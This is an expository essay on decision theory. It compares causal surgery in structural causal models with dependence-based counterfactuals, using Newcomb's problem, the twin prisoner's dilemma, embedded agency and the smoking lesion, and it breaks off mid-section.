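# Causal surgery and dependence-based counterfactuals: how an agent inside its own world model can compare actions

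## The problem of choosing from inside one's own model of the world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. The usual method is to list the acts open to the agent, work out what would happen if it performed each one, and choose the act with the best prospects. The second step is difficult because the agent will perform only one of the acts, so it has to compare that act's outcome with outcomes that never happen. Philosophers use the term "counterfactual" for a statement about what would have followed from an event that did not occur.

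Two methods for supplying these counterfactuals dominate the discussion. Causal surgery works on a causal model, which is a set of variables, each fixed by its direct causes and an independent error term, drawn as a graph with arrows from cause to effect. The agent removes the links between its act and the act's causes, sets the act to a different value and works out the effects. With a dependence-based method, the agent works out which parts of the world depend on its decision, including parts that its act does not cause, and varies them together with the decision. The two methods agree in most everyday choices, but they can disagree when the world contains copies of the agent or accurate predictions of what it will do.

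### Why a plain "if" will not do

In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. The philosopher Nelson Goodman started from this rule in his work on counterfactuals, *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947). His example, as Salamon (2009) quotes it in *Decision theory*, is a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and never heated. If it had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted. Under the logical rule, that statement is true because the butter never reached 150°F, but so is the statement that at 150°F it would not have melted. Goodman's problem is to define the stronger sense of "if" that people use when they assert the first statement and deny the second.

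Salamon's interest in the butter is practical, because an agent comparing acts faces Goodman's problem with every act it will not perform. Suppose an agent can pick up a one-dollar bill or a hundred-dollar bill but not both, a case from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), and suppose it will pick up the hundred. On the plain reading, it is true that if the agent takes the one-dollar bill it will end up with a million dollars, and also true that if it takes the one-dollar bill it will end up with nothing. An agent that ranked its options by such true statements could justify any ranking.

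Even a complete description of the world may not tell an agent what would happen if it acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one act, so a complete description of that environment includes that act and its results but nothing about the alternatives. To evaluate an alternative, the agent has to construct an environment in which a deterministic part does something it does not in fact do. That requires a theory of counterfactuals, and Soares and Fallenstein held that no satisfactory one existed.

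### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

Most decision theorists agree about what to do once the counterfactuals are in hand. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which represents how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome, if a) × U(outcome)

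The sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam, where studying means missing out on fun. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. If her chance of passing is 90% when she studies and 20% when she does not, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. This is true even though she is better off having had the fun whether she passes or fails, because she is more likely to pass if she studies.

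Evidential and causal decision theory differ in how they interpret the "if" in the probability of an outcome if an agent performs an act. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Both make the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act, but CDT takes the dependence to be "causal rather than merely evidential", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

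The difference doesn't matter for the student, since studying both raises her chance of passing and is a sign that she will pass, but it does matter in the example of the two bills. Conditioning on a fact means updating one's beliefs as if one had learned it, which also changes beliefs about its causes. If Yudkowsky and Soares's agent learned that she had picked up the one-dollar bill, she would infer that she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was paying a thousand dollars for one-dollar bills. But with the street as it is, taking the one instead of the hundred would leave her 99 dollars poorer. Causal theorists therefore warn against using conditional probabilities to compare acts. Evidential theorists can reply, as Schwarz stresses, that conditional probability is well understood and causation is not.

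### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the two theories conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars. The other is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if she expected the agent to take both. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

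| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money. An evidential theorist conditions on each act in turn:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So an agent that follows EDT takes one box. A causal theorist uses the same probability q that the box is full for both acts, since neither act affects the contents. One box is then worth 1,000,000q and two boxes are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever q is. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes dominates, meaning that it does better in every state that the agent's act doesn't affect.

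The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With accuracy r, the conditional expectations are equal when r × 1,000,000 = (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000, which gives r = 0.5005. Many readers of *Scientific American* found the same threshold, according to Nozick's survey of their letters, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). The accuracy must hold both for people who take one box and for people who take both, a condition that Neal (2026) makes explicit in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. If 99 people in a hundred took both boxes, a predictor who forecast "both" every time would be right 99% of the time. But the one person who took a single box would find it empty, so an evidential theorist would have no reason to take one box.

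Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Of the other writers, thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four denied that the predictor could exist, and five proposed to cheat. Nozick complained that the one-boxers had not faced the difficulty of the problem. A two-boxer expects to find the opaque box empty and to leave with 1,000 dollars, and she still thinks that taking both is the better choice. Many one-boxers supposed instead that she hopes to outwit the predictor.

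Nozick himself argued from a different case, in which a man does not know whether S or T was his father. S died young of a hereditary disease, and anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency towards scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but reasons that becoming an academic would show that S was probably his father and that he would die young. So he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice is evidence about who the father was but has no influence on it. If dominance is the right guide for the son, anyone who defends taking one box must explain why it fails in Newcomb's problem. One weakness of the example is that the son's preference for scholarship is already evidence of the gene, so his choice may tell him little that is new. Nozick also allowed that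 the verdict on a clear case may not carry over to a difficult one, because whatever makes the second case difficult may be a reason to decide it differently.

Schwarz gives another argument for taking both boxes, one that doesn't involve genes. Suppose a friend can see into the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so you know her advice before she gives it. Yet one-boxers leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Two-boxers usually answer that the one-boxers had better options to begin with, much as business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but not because of their tickets. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the predictor fills the box according to a forecast of your choice, while an airline doesn't make people rich according to forecasts of who will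 buy a business-class ticket. Fifty-seven years after Nozick's paper, Neal still finds no consensus.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Replacing Newcomb's predictor with a second agent removes some of the problem's strangeness. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents that know they are identical. They cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect once. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

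| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose an agent following CDT thinks its twin will cooperate with probability p. Its own act has no effect on the twin's, so p is the same whichever act it chooses. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1. An agent following EDT conditions on its own act and infers that the twin will do the same. It therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

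David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner". With the payoffs above, an agent receives 2 if its twin cooperates, and 1 more if it defects itself. The 2 corresponds to the million, which depends on someone else, and the 1 corresponds to the visible thousand, which the agent can always take. The twin doesn't have to be a perfect match. If the other agent matches one's act nine times in ten, the conditional expectations are 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. With these payoffs, defecting has the higher conditional expectation only when the probability of a match falls below three in four.

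The case for cooperating rests on the fact that two identical deterministic agents in identical situations cannot act differently, even though neither one's act causes the other's. The two-box argument leaves out this logical connection. When the causal theorist holds the twin's act constant and varies her own, half of the situations she compares are impossible. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a defect in causal reasoning. Many decision theorists do not, and hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational because each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. The two sides agree on the payoffs and the causal facts but disagree about which impossible or unrealized situations an agent should consider.

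### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The seemingly simple question "what would happen if I did this?" is contentious. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the difficulty to a picture of the agent that decision theory usually takes for granted. In the paper's example, Alexei is playing a video game. He gets information only through the screen and acts only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, and Alexei can hold all of it in his head. He can easily work out what a different button press would do by feeding it into the function and looking at the result. He never has to think about himself, because he is outside the game.

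AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, has the same layout. The agent sends out actions, receives observations and rewards, and weighs every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. No computer could run AIXI itself, so the agent has more computing power than any of the worlds it considers.

Emmy, the other character, is playing real life. She is an embedded agent, part of the world that she models, and has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a full model of it. She can reason about herself and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of material as everything else. Most importantly here, she has no function into which she can feed different actions, because she has only one environment and what she will do is a fact about it.

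Both problems above fit naturally into Emmy's picture but not into Alexei's. The predictor fills the opaque box before the agent moves, so its contents cannot be an output that responds to the move, yet the two match 99 times in a hundred. A world much larger than the agent can produce this match because it has room for a second copy of the agent or a detailed model of it. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. On a functionalist view, which identifies a mind by what it does rather than what it is made of, the person deliberating could then not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Her choice might therefore cause the predictor to fill the box, and Neal concludes that even CDT would then recommend taking one box. For cruder predictors, which rely on statistical patterns among people, he defends taking both boxes.

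### What a method has to settle

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the task in a way that fits all the rival theories. For each act, the agent alters its model of the world to build a hypothetical, which represents how things would stand if it performed that act, and then computes an expected utility from that hypothetical. The theories differ over how to alter the model. Any proposed method must specify what the agent should replace, what it should hold fixed, and what it should let change along with the act.

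The obvious thing to replace is the act itself. In causal models this is an intervention, written do(X = x), which sets a variable to a chosen value and removes the influence of its usual causes. But Salamon points out that the formalism does not specify which variable to set. An agent could instead replace the physical make-up that produces its act, or the output of the computation it carries out.

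In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has a thousand-dollar advantage only if the contents of the opaque box are held constant while the act varies. Lewis made the causal theorist's version of this step exact with dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its present acts.

That leaves the changes that come with the act, which in CDT are only its effects. In functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, the agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision computation wherever that computation is carried out. The twin's act therefore changes too, and so does the forecast of a predictor who has modelled the agent well. The gene in Nozick's example must not change, though it is also correlated with the choice. Treating the twin and the gene differently requires a way to divide the world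 into a part that depends on the agent and a part that does not, and it is far from obvious that a world containing the agent can be divided like that.

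## Replacing a variable in a causal model

Causal surgery requires a description of how each part of the world depends on the others, which a causal model gives as a set of equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modeling to the 1920s, especially to the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists have since used it to predict what would happen if someone changed one part of a system. Decision theorists use it the same way, treating the agent's act as the part that changes.

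### Equations and error terms

The standard example is the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than non-smokers, and the question is whether this correlation gives someone who would enjoy smoking a reason to abstain.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the problem as a set of structural equations, one for each variable. Let L stand for the lesion, S for smoking and C for cancer, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Leaving out utility, and assuming that smoking is harmless, the equations are:

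L := f_L(ε_L)

S := f_S(L, ε_S)

C := f_C(L, ε_C)

The right-hand side of each equation contains the variable's direct causes and an error term ε, which represents everything else that influences the variable. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, so a structural equation can't be rearranged like an ordinary one. For example, rearranging the equation for smoking would wrongly imply that smoking influences the lesion. The graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation, so here the arrows run from L to S and from L to C. A graph's arrows must never form a loop.

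Once the error terms have values, the equations determine everything else. Sjölander therefore represents an individual agent as one set of values for the error terms, and a population as a probability distribution over such sets. For example, ε_S could be a random number between 0 and 1. A person with the lesion smokes if her number is below 0.9, and a person without it smokes if hers is below 0.2.

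The error terms must be independent of one another. If stress led people to smoke and also gave them cancer, it would be part of both ε_S and ε_C, and the two would be correlated. Sjölander's remedy is to add stress to the model as a variable of its own. With independent error terms, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, where pa_i stands for the direct causes of variable i:

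P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(x_i | pa_i)

For the lesion this gives P(L, S, C) = P(L) × P(S | L) × P(C | L). Suppose that 30% of people have the lesion, that the probability of smoking is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.2 without it, and that the probability of cancer is 0.8 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. A population of 1,000 people then divides as follows.

| | People | Of whom with cancer |
|---|---|---|
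| Lesion, smoker | 270 | 216 |
| Lesion, non-smoker | 30 | 24 |
| No lesion, smoker | 140 | 14 |
| No lesion, non-smoker | 560 | 56 |

Conditioning on smoking means looking only at the 410 smokers, of whom 230 have cancer, a probability of about 0.56. Among the 590 non-smokers, 80 have cancer, or about 0.14. Smokers get cancer about four times as often, even though smoking has no effect on cancer in this model, because about two-thirds of smokers have the lesion and only one in twenty non-smokers does.

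### Deleting an equation

To carry out the intervention do(S = 1), the modeller replaces the equation for smoking with S := 1. The equations for the lesion and cancer stay the same, as does the distribution of the error terms. In the graph, the arrow from the lesion to smoking disappears. Econometricians were already altering equations this way in the 1940s, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called it "wiping out" an equation, according to Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

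Deleting an equation removes one factor from the product. If the intervention sets variable j to the value b, the probability of the remaining variables is

P(all other variables | do(X_j = b)) = Π P(x_i | pa_i), over every i except j,

with b in place of X_j wherever X_j is a direct cause of something else. This is the truncated factorisation. For the lesion, the factor P(S | L) drops out and leaves P(L) × P(C | L). The probability of cancer is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. It is the same under do(S = 0), since smoking doesn't appear in the equation for cancer.

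Suppose an agent values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10. If she conditions on her act, smoking is worth 1 − 5.6 = −4.6 and abstaining is worth −1.4, so EDT has her abstain. If she intervenes, smoking is worth 1 − 3.1 = −2.1 and abstaining is worth −3.1, so CDT has her smoke. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) traces the disagreement to one term. EDT weighs the outcomes by the probability of the hidden state given the act, here P(L | S), while CDT uses P(L). In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box.

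Most people's intuitions favour CDT in the lesion case. Everitt and his co-authors prefer a version with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, because everyone knows that smoking does cause lung cancer. They also offer the evidential theorist the reply that if an act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, the agent should treat it as evidence about the hidden state, regardless of the causal structure.

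In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017), the computer scientist Judea Pearl rejects conditioning as a guide to action. Patients who relied on it would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. He describes an intervention as "mini-surgery", the smallest change to the model that makes the act happen. His formula for the result divides the original probability of each combination by the probability of the act given its past. In the table, the 216 smokers with both the lesion and cancer become 216 / 0.9 = 240, and the 14 smokers with cancer but no lesion become 14 / 0.2 = 70. The total is 310 in every thousand, which matches the earlier figure of 0.31.

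The division can be interpreted as an intervention that turns each non-smoker into a smoker with the same past. The 270 smokers with the lesion are joined by 30 people and the 140 without it by 560, so 300 people in the population still have the lesion. Conditioning on smoking instead discards the non-smokers and lets the smokers represent everyone. Pearl uses this interpretation to connect surgery with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, in which the probability of each possible world that an assumption excludes moves to the most similar worlds that remain. Surgery and Lewis's theory agree if all worlds with the same history up to the act count as equally similar and receive probability in proportion to what they already had.

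Surgery is defined only for definite acts. In Pearl's example, a diner who had a terrible meal at restaurant 1 says they should have asked the taxi driver to take them to either of the other two restaurants in town. Suppose 10% of drivers take everyone to restaurant 3, while the rest go to restaurant 1 eight times in nine and to restaurant 2 otherwise. Overall, restaurants 2 and 3 are equally likely, at 10% each. But if each driver kept to her habits and left out restaurant 1, 90% would go to restaurant 2. The model doesn't specify what drivers do when they have fewer options, so "restaurant 2 or restaurant 3" has no definite result. Pearl regards this as a useful warning that the description of the act is ambiguous.

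The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside the system, with no essential connection to human action, so no experimenter is necessary. This description leaves open whether an agent's own choice counts as an intervention.

### Counterfactuals about a particular case

An agent can use an intervention to predict what would happen across a population, or to someone about whom it knows nothing further. A counterfactual about a particular person can also draw on what actually happened to her. To compute it in a causal model, the agent infers the error terms from the evidence, replaces the variable, and then recomputes the other variables.

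Bareinboim and his co-authors give the case of a patient, S, who took a treatment and died. Would she have survived without it? Let T stand for treatment and R for recovery, and let both error terms be fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. One of their models is:

T := ε_T

R := T × ε_R + (1 − T) × (1 − ε_R)

Half the patients have ε_R = 1 and recover only if they receive the treatment. The other half have ε_R = 0 and recover only if they don't.

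1. Infer the error terms. The patient took the treatment, so ε_T = 1. For treated patients, R equals ε_R, and she died, so ε_R = 0.
2. Replace the equation for treatment with T := 0.
3. Recompute. R is now 0 × 0 + 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so she would have survived.

In this case the evidence determines the error terms exactly. More often it only makes some values more likely, and the third step gives a probability. Another model in the same work describes a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors give it mostly to resistant patients. About 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients, which makes the drug look good. But giving it to everyone would save only 25%, while giving it to nobody would save 40%. The doctors were still mostly right about whom to treat, and about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have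 lived if they had taken the drug.

The smoking lesion also shows the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual. If we know nothing else about a person, do(S = 0) gives a cancer probability of 0.31. But for a smoker who already has cancer, the first step of the counterfactual calculation keeps the lesion status and the error term that led to her cancer. Smoking does not appear in the equation for cancer, so she would certainly have had cancer even if she had not smoked.

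### Setting a variable to the value it already had

If patient S's treatment is set to 1, the value it actually had, she dies just as she did. This is the consistency property. Write Y(x, ε) for the value that Y takes when an intervention sets X to x in the case with error terms ε. Then

if X(ε) = x, then Y(x, ε) = Y(ε).

The deleted equation was already producing x, so the other equations receive the same inputs as before. Sjölander finds the same idea in a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote that if I actually do a, then among the worlds in which I do a, the one most like the actual world is the actual world itself.

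Some epidemiologists treat consistency as an assumption that rules out side effects of the treatment. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (2010), Pearl argues that it is instead a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, and that it needs no change even when different versions of a treatment have side effects. He is right about the model, because consistency follows from the definition of surgery by the proof just given. That proof does not show whether a model accurately describes a real treatment.

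Conditioning on smoking gives a cancer probability of 0.56 and intervening gives 0.31, even though consistency holds, because conditioning covers only the people who already smoke while do(S = 1) covers everyone. The 410 people who already smoke keep their cancer probability of 0.56 when an intervention makes them smoke. The 590 who don't smoke also keep theirs, at 0.14, because smoking is harmless in this model. Averaging over both groups gives 0.41 × 0.56 + 0.59 × 0.14, or about 0.31.

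Sjölander concludes that it makes little sense to distinguish causal from evidential utility for a single agent, since an act brings the same utility whether she chooses it or an intervention imposes it. On this view, EDT and CDT differ because they average over many possible agents. But this principle, called consistency, applies only to the act the agent actually performs. If her error terms lead her to smoke, consistency does not determine what would happen if she abstained, which she also needs to know when deliberating.

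### Changing one equation and keeping the rest

Surgery assumes modularity, which means that one equation can be replaced without changing the others. In terms of probability, a variable's distribution given its direct causes must stay the same under interventions on other variables. For the smoking lesion, P(C | L, do(S = 1)) must equal P(C | L). If the only way to make people smoke were a drug that also made the lesion more dangerous, the calculated value of 0.31 would be wrong.

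The main objection to modularity is that two equations may describe a single mechanism that nobody could take apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses Eric Hiddleston's example of a cannon that produces a flash and a bang at the same time when lit. Nobody has lit it, so there has been neither. Most people would accept that if there had been a flash, there would have been a bang. In the model, the flash and the bang have separate equations, and each depends only on whether someone lit the cannon. To set the flash to 1, the modeller deletes its equation and leaves the cannon unlit, which gives a flash without a bang. Hiddleston is arguing against surgery as an account of what ordinary counterfactual sentences mean. But the case also raises a problem for modularity, because if both effects come from one explosion, there may be no way to produce the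 flash without the bang.

A defender can reply that an agent needs the answer that surgery gives. Someone who wants a bang but can only make a flash, say with a lamp, should know that the flash won't help. Anyone who relies on the ordinary sentence is reasoning backwards from the flash to its probable cause, which is the same mistake as tampering with a barometer to prevent a storm. This reply is convincing when a lamp is available. When nothing could produce the flash alone, the defender has to say instead that the model is wrong, because it gives two equations to one mechanism. Dmitri Gallow's *A Theory of Structural Determination* takes a position of this kind, defining the relation that an equation expresses so that any correct model is modular. That answers the objection in principle, but it makes it harder to show that a model is correct, since equations can fit every observation and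 still be the wrong ones to cut.

### Why the graph must come first

Another model fits the table of 1,000 people above equally well. In this model, smoking causes the lesion and the lesion causes cancer, so the arrows run from S to L and from L to C. The probability of smoking is 0.41, and the probability of the lesion is 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66 for smokers and 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 0.05 for non-smokers. Cancer depends on the lesion as before. Every combination has the same probability as in the first model, because P(S) × P(L | S) equals P(L) × P(S | L).

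Surgery, however, gives a different result in the second model. Nothing in its graph causes smoking, so do(S = 1) removes only the factor P(S) and leaves P(L | S) in place. The probability of cancer is then 0.56 under do(S = 1) and 0.14 under do(S = 0), the same as from conditioning. With the utilities given earlier, an agent following CDT would smoke if she believed the first model and abstain if she believed the second, but she could not learn which was correct from any survey of smoking, lesions and cancer.

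Bareinboim and his co-authors prove that for any causal model, another model has the same observed probabilities but gives different results for some intervention. This is why Everitt and his co-authors define the do-operator only for probability distributions that come with a causal graph. If the graph is known and the error terms are independent, the modeller can calculate the result of any intervention from the observed probabilities, without knowing the exact form of the equations.

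Hidden common causes make it harder to infer the effect of setting a variable from observed probabilities. Bareinboim and his co-authors construct two models with the same graph and the same observed probabilities, in which an unobserved factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. Setting the treatment to 1 produces the outcome with probability 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

A randomised experiment can often settle causal questions that observation can't, because it replaces the equation for the treatment with a coin flip. If a lottery decided who smoked and 31% of each group developed cancer, that would support the first model of the lesion, whereas rates of 56% and 14% would support the second. But even a perfect experiment may not settle counterfactuals about individuals. In a rival model of patient S's treatment, recovery depends only on ε_R, so the treatment never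 makes any difference and she would have died anyway. Half the patients in each group recover under both, so no trial could distinguish the models.

An agent who faces a choice once usually can't experiment first, so she must already have a causal graph when she decides. Philosophers stipulate the graph in their examples, as when they say that the lesion causes smoking. How much surgery explains depends on what the equations mean. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock interpret each equation as a basic counterfactual. On that reading, surgery derives complicated counterfactuals from simpler ones that are already assumed. Pearl interprets the equations as mechanisms or laws. His reading comes closer to answering Goodman's problem of the unheated butter, provided that we can identify the laws without already knowing what would have happened if the butter had been heated.

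## Whether an agent's own choice is an intervention

In the smoking lesion problem, conditioning on smoking gives a cancer probability of 0.56 and intervening gives 0.31. An experimenter who makes people smoke should clearly use 0.31. The right figure is less obvious for someone deciding whether to smoke, because her choice comes from her own tastes and habits, which the lesion may have shaped. It seems to be 0.56 if her choice is an ordinary event with ordinary causes, but it is 0.31 if her choice is an intervention.

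Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that evidential and causal decision theorists share a rule of rational choice but disagree about what kind of event a decision is, specifically whether it is an intervention.

### One rule and two events

Evidential and causal theorists both use EDT's rule, which is to maximise expected utility conditional on an event. An evidential theorist takes that event to be the act, and a causal theorist takes it to be an intervention that brings the act about. We can model the intervention by adding a variable I to the lesion graph, with an arrow from I to smoking and no arrows into I. Its values are "make her smoke", "make her abstain" and "leave her alone". If I is "leave her alone", smoking follows its usual equation. Otherwise I determines whether she smokes, whether or not she has the lesion.

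Under the causal Markov condition, an axiom of graphical causal models, a variable is independent of everything except its effects once the values of its direct causes are given. Nothing in the graph causes I, and I does not affect the lesion, so learning that I is "make her smoke" leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.3. The probability of cancer is then 0.31, the same as from graph surgery, although this calculation only conditions on an event and deletes no equation. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber defends the general thesis that probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind. In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on an intervention leaves the probability of a full box unchanged, so the expected payoff is 1,000 dollars higher for taking both boxes than for taking one.

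Reuben Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes Glymour and Meek's view that causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making". If they are right, a causal theorist can accept the evidential theorist's simplest argument, that an agent should do whatever makes good outcomes most probable, and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

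The reconciliation requires the agent to give interventions some positive probability. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that Glymour and Meek treat the variable I as actually having the value "leave her alone", which makes its other values hypothetical. But the standard definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the event being conditioned on, so it doesn't apply when that probability is zero. An agent who is certain that she isn't intervening can still ask what would happen if she did, but then she is no longer using EDT's rule.

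### Reasons for treating a choice as an intervention

Pearl starts from the observation that people describe an option by its immediate result, such as a wall being painted red, and want to know what would follow once that result was firmly in place. Conditioning can answer a different question, as in his example of a doctor who would recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to a patient whose gender she didn't know.

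For example, suppose the drug raises men's recovery rate from 80% to 90% and women's from 30% to 40%, but nine in ten of the people who take it are women and nine in ten of those who don't are men. Then 45% of the people who take it recover, compared with 75% of the rest. A doctor who conditioned on her patient taking the drug would infer that the patient was probably a woman and expect a poor result. But her prescription doesn't affect the patient's gender, so she should treat it as an intervention.

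This argument is convincing for the doctor because her decision is independent of the hidden cause, but it doesn't show that every decision is. For example, someone whose lesion gives her a taste for cigarettes can't assume that her choice whether to smoke is independent of the lesion.

Ellery Eells and Huw Price argued that an agent's evidence about herself can break the correlation between her choice and the lesion. If the lesion affects her choice only through a craving, and she already knows how strong the craving is, then choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Stern replies that this argument fails if a predictor also considers whether people act on their inclinations.

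Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) takes up Glymour and Meek's view that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. According to Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Hitchcock thinks causal models help an agent state both her assumptions about the causal structure and the question she is asking. He also finds an advantage in cases of exotic choice, where the agent already has evidence about the outcome of her choice.

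In one such case, an oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that it causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that her lungs will blacken. Some versions of CDT advise her to abstain, because smoking would still raise the objective chance of cancer. Stern thinks she should clearly smoke, since her lungs will blacken whatever she does. Hitchcock's method also recommends smoking. The agent first treats her choice as an intervention and then conditions on the blackened lungs, after which smoking does not change how likely she thinks cancer is. Hitchcock insists on this order because he holds that a person who makes a choice is intervening.

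In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent has good evidence that she isn't intervening, because the predictor is nearly always right and she has no reason to think herself an exception. According to Stern, a two-boxer can respond that a choice is genuine only if the other factors in the model don't cause it, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening, however likely it is.

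This response preserves the causal verdict, but it has the serious drawback that the agent must plan for a situation she is almost certain she isn't in. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern himself argued that the agent should be certain she can't intervene in some versions of Newcomb's problem and unsure whether she can in others, and that both kinds are genuine decision problems.

### Choices with no error term

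In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz argues that suitable interventions may not exist. An intervention, in the technical sense, requires a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the model. The error term in the act's equation normally provides one. In Newcomb's problem, though, the agent's disposition might fully determine her choice. Any mistakes by the predictor would then come only from imperfect evidence about that disposition, and the equation for the choice would have no error term through which to intervene.

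The agent would still face a decision in the ordinary sense. She would lack only libertarian freedom, the ability to choose in a way that earlier causes don't determine. Schwarz points out that almost nobody thinks robots have this freedom, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory to program them. The identical deterministic twins in the prisoner's dilemma also face a decision without this freedom.

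A defender of surgery can correctly answer that the modeller doesn't need an error term to replace a deterministic equation for the choice. Schwarz's argument therefore doesn't refute surgery as a way to calculate, but it does undermine Glymour and Meek's reconciliation. If the agent's disposition determines her choice, there is no intervention event to which she can give a positive probability. The do-operator then describes a hypothetical that conflicts with how she chooses, and the defender needs a separate reason why it should guide her.

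### Interventions outside the agent's control

Schwarz's next case does have an error term. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her reach for one box. They are independent of her disposition and therefore of the forecast, so they meet the technical definition of an intervention. But she doesn't control them, and they need not respond to anything she believes or wants. If she conditions on an intervention to take one box, she works out how she would fare if a twitch moved her hand, which doesn't show what she should decide.

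Counting only decisions as interventions excludes the twitch, but a good predictor can forecast a decision that reflects the agent's beliefs and desires. Schwarz argues in a later post, *IDT again*, that a Newcomb agent's decision can hardly be an error term, because she should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. The interventionist needs an event that belongs to the agent but is independent of her make-up, and such an event is hard to find in Newcomb's problem.

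### When an intervention is evidence about the chances

Schwarz's remaining objection applies even if the agent has an intervention that is under her control and independent of the act's other causes. It comes from Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), and Schwarz works it out with numbers. It depends on the difference between chance, an objective probability, and credence, the agent's degree of belief.

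Suppose an act A and an outcome O share a common cause, but A doesn't influence O. Let I = 1 mean that the agent intervenes to perform A. She is certain of this causal structure but divides her credence equally between two hypotheses about the chances, H1 and H2. Under both, I and O are independent.

| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's credence in the hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that I = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
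| Chance that O = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Write Cr for her credence. She sets it by the chances, averaging where she is unsure of them.

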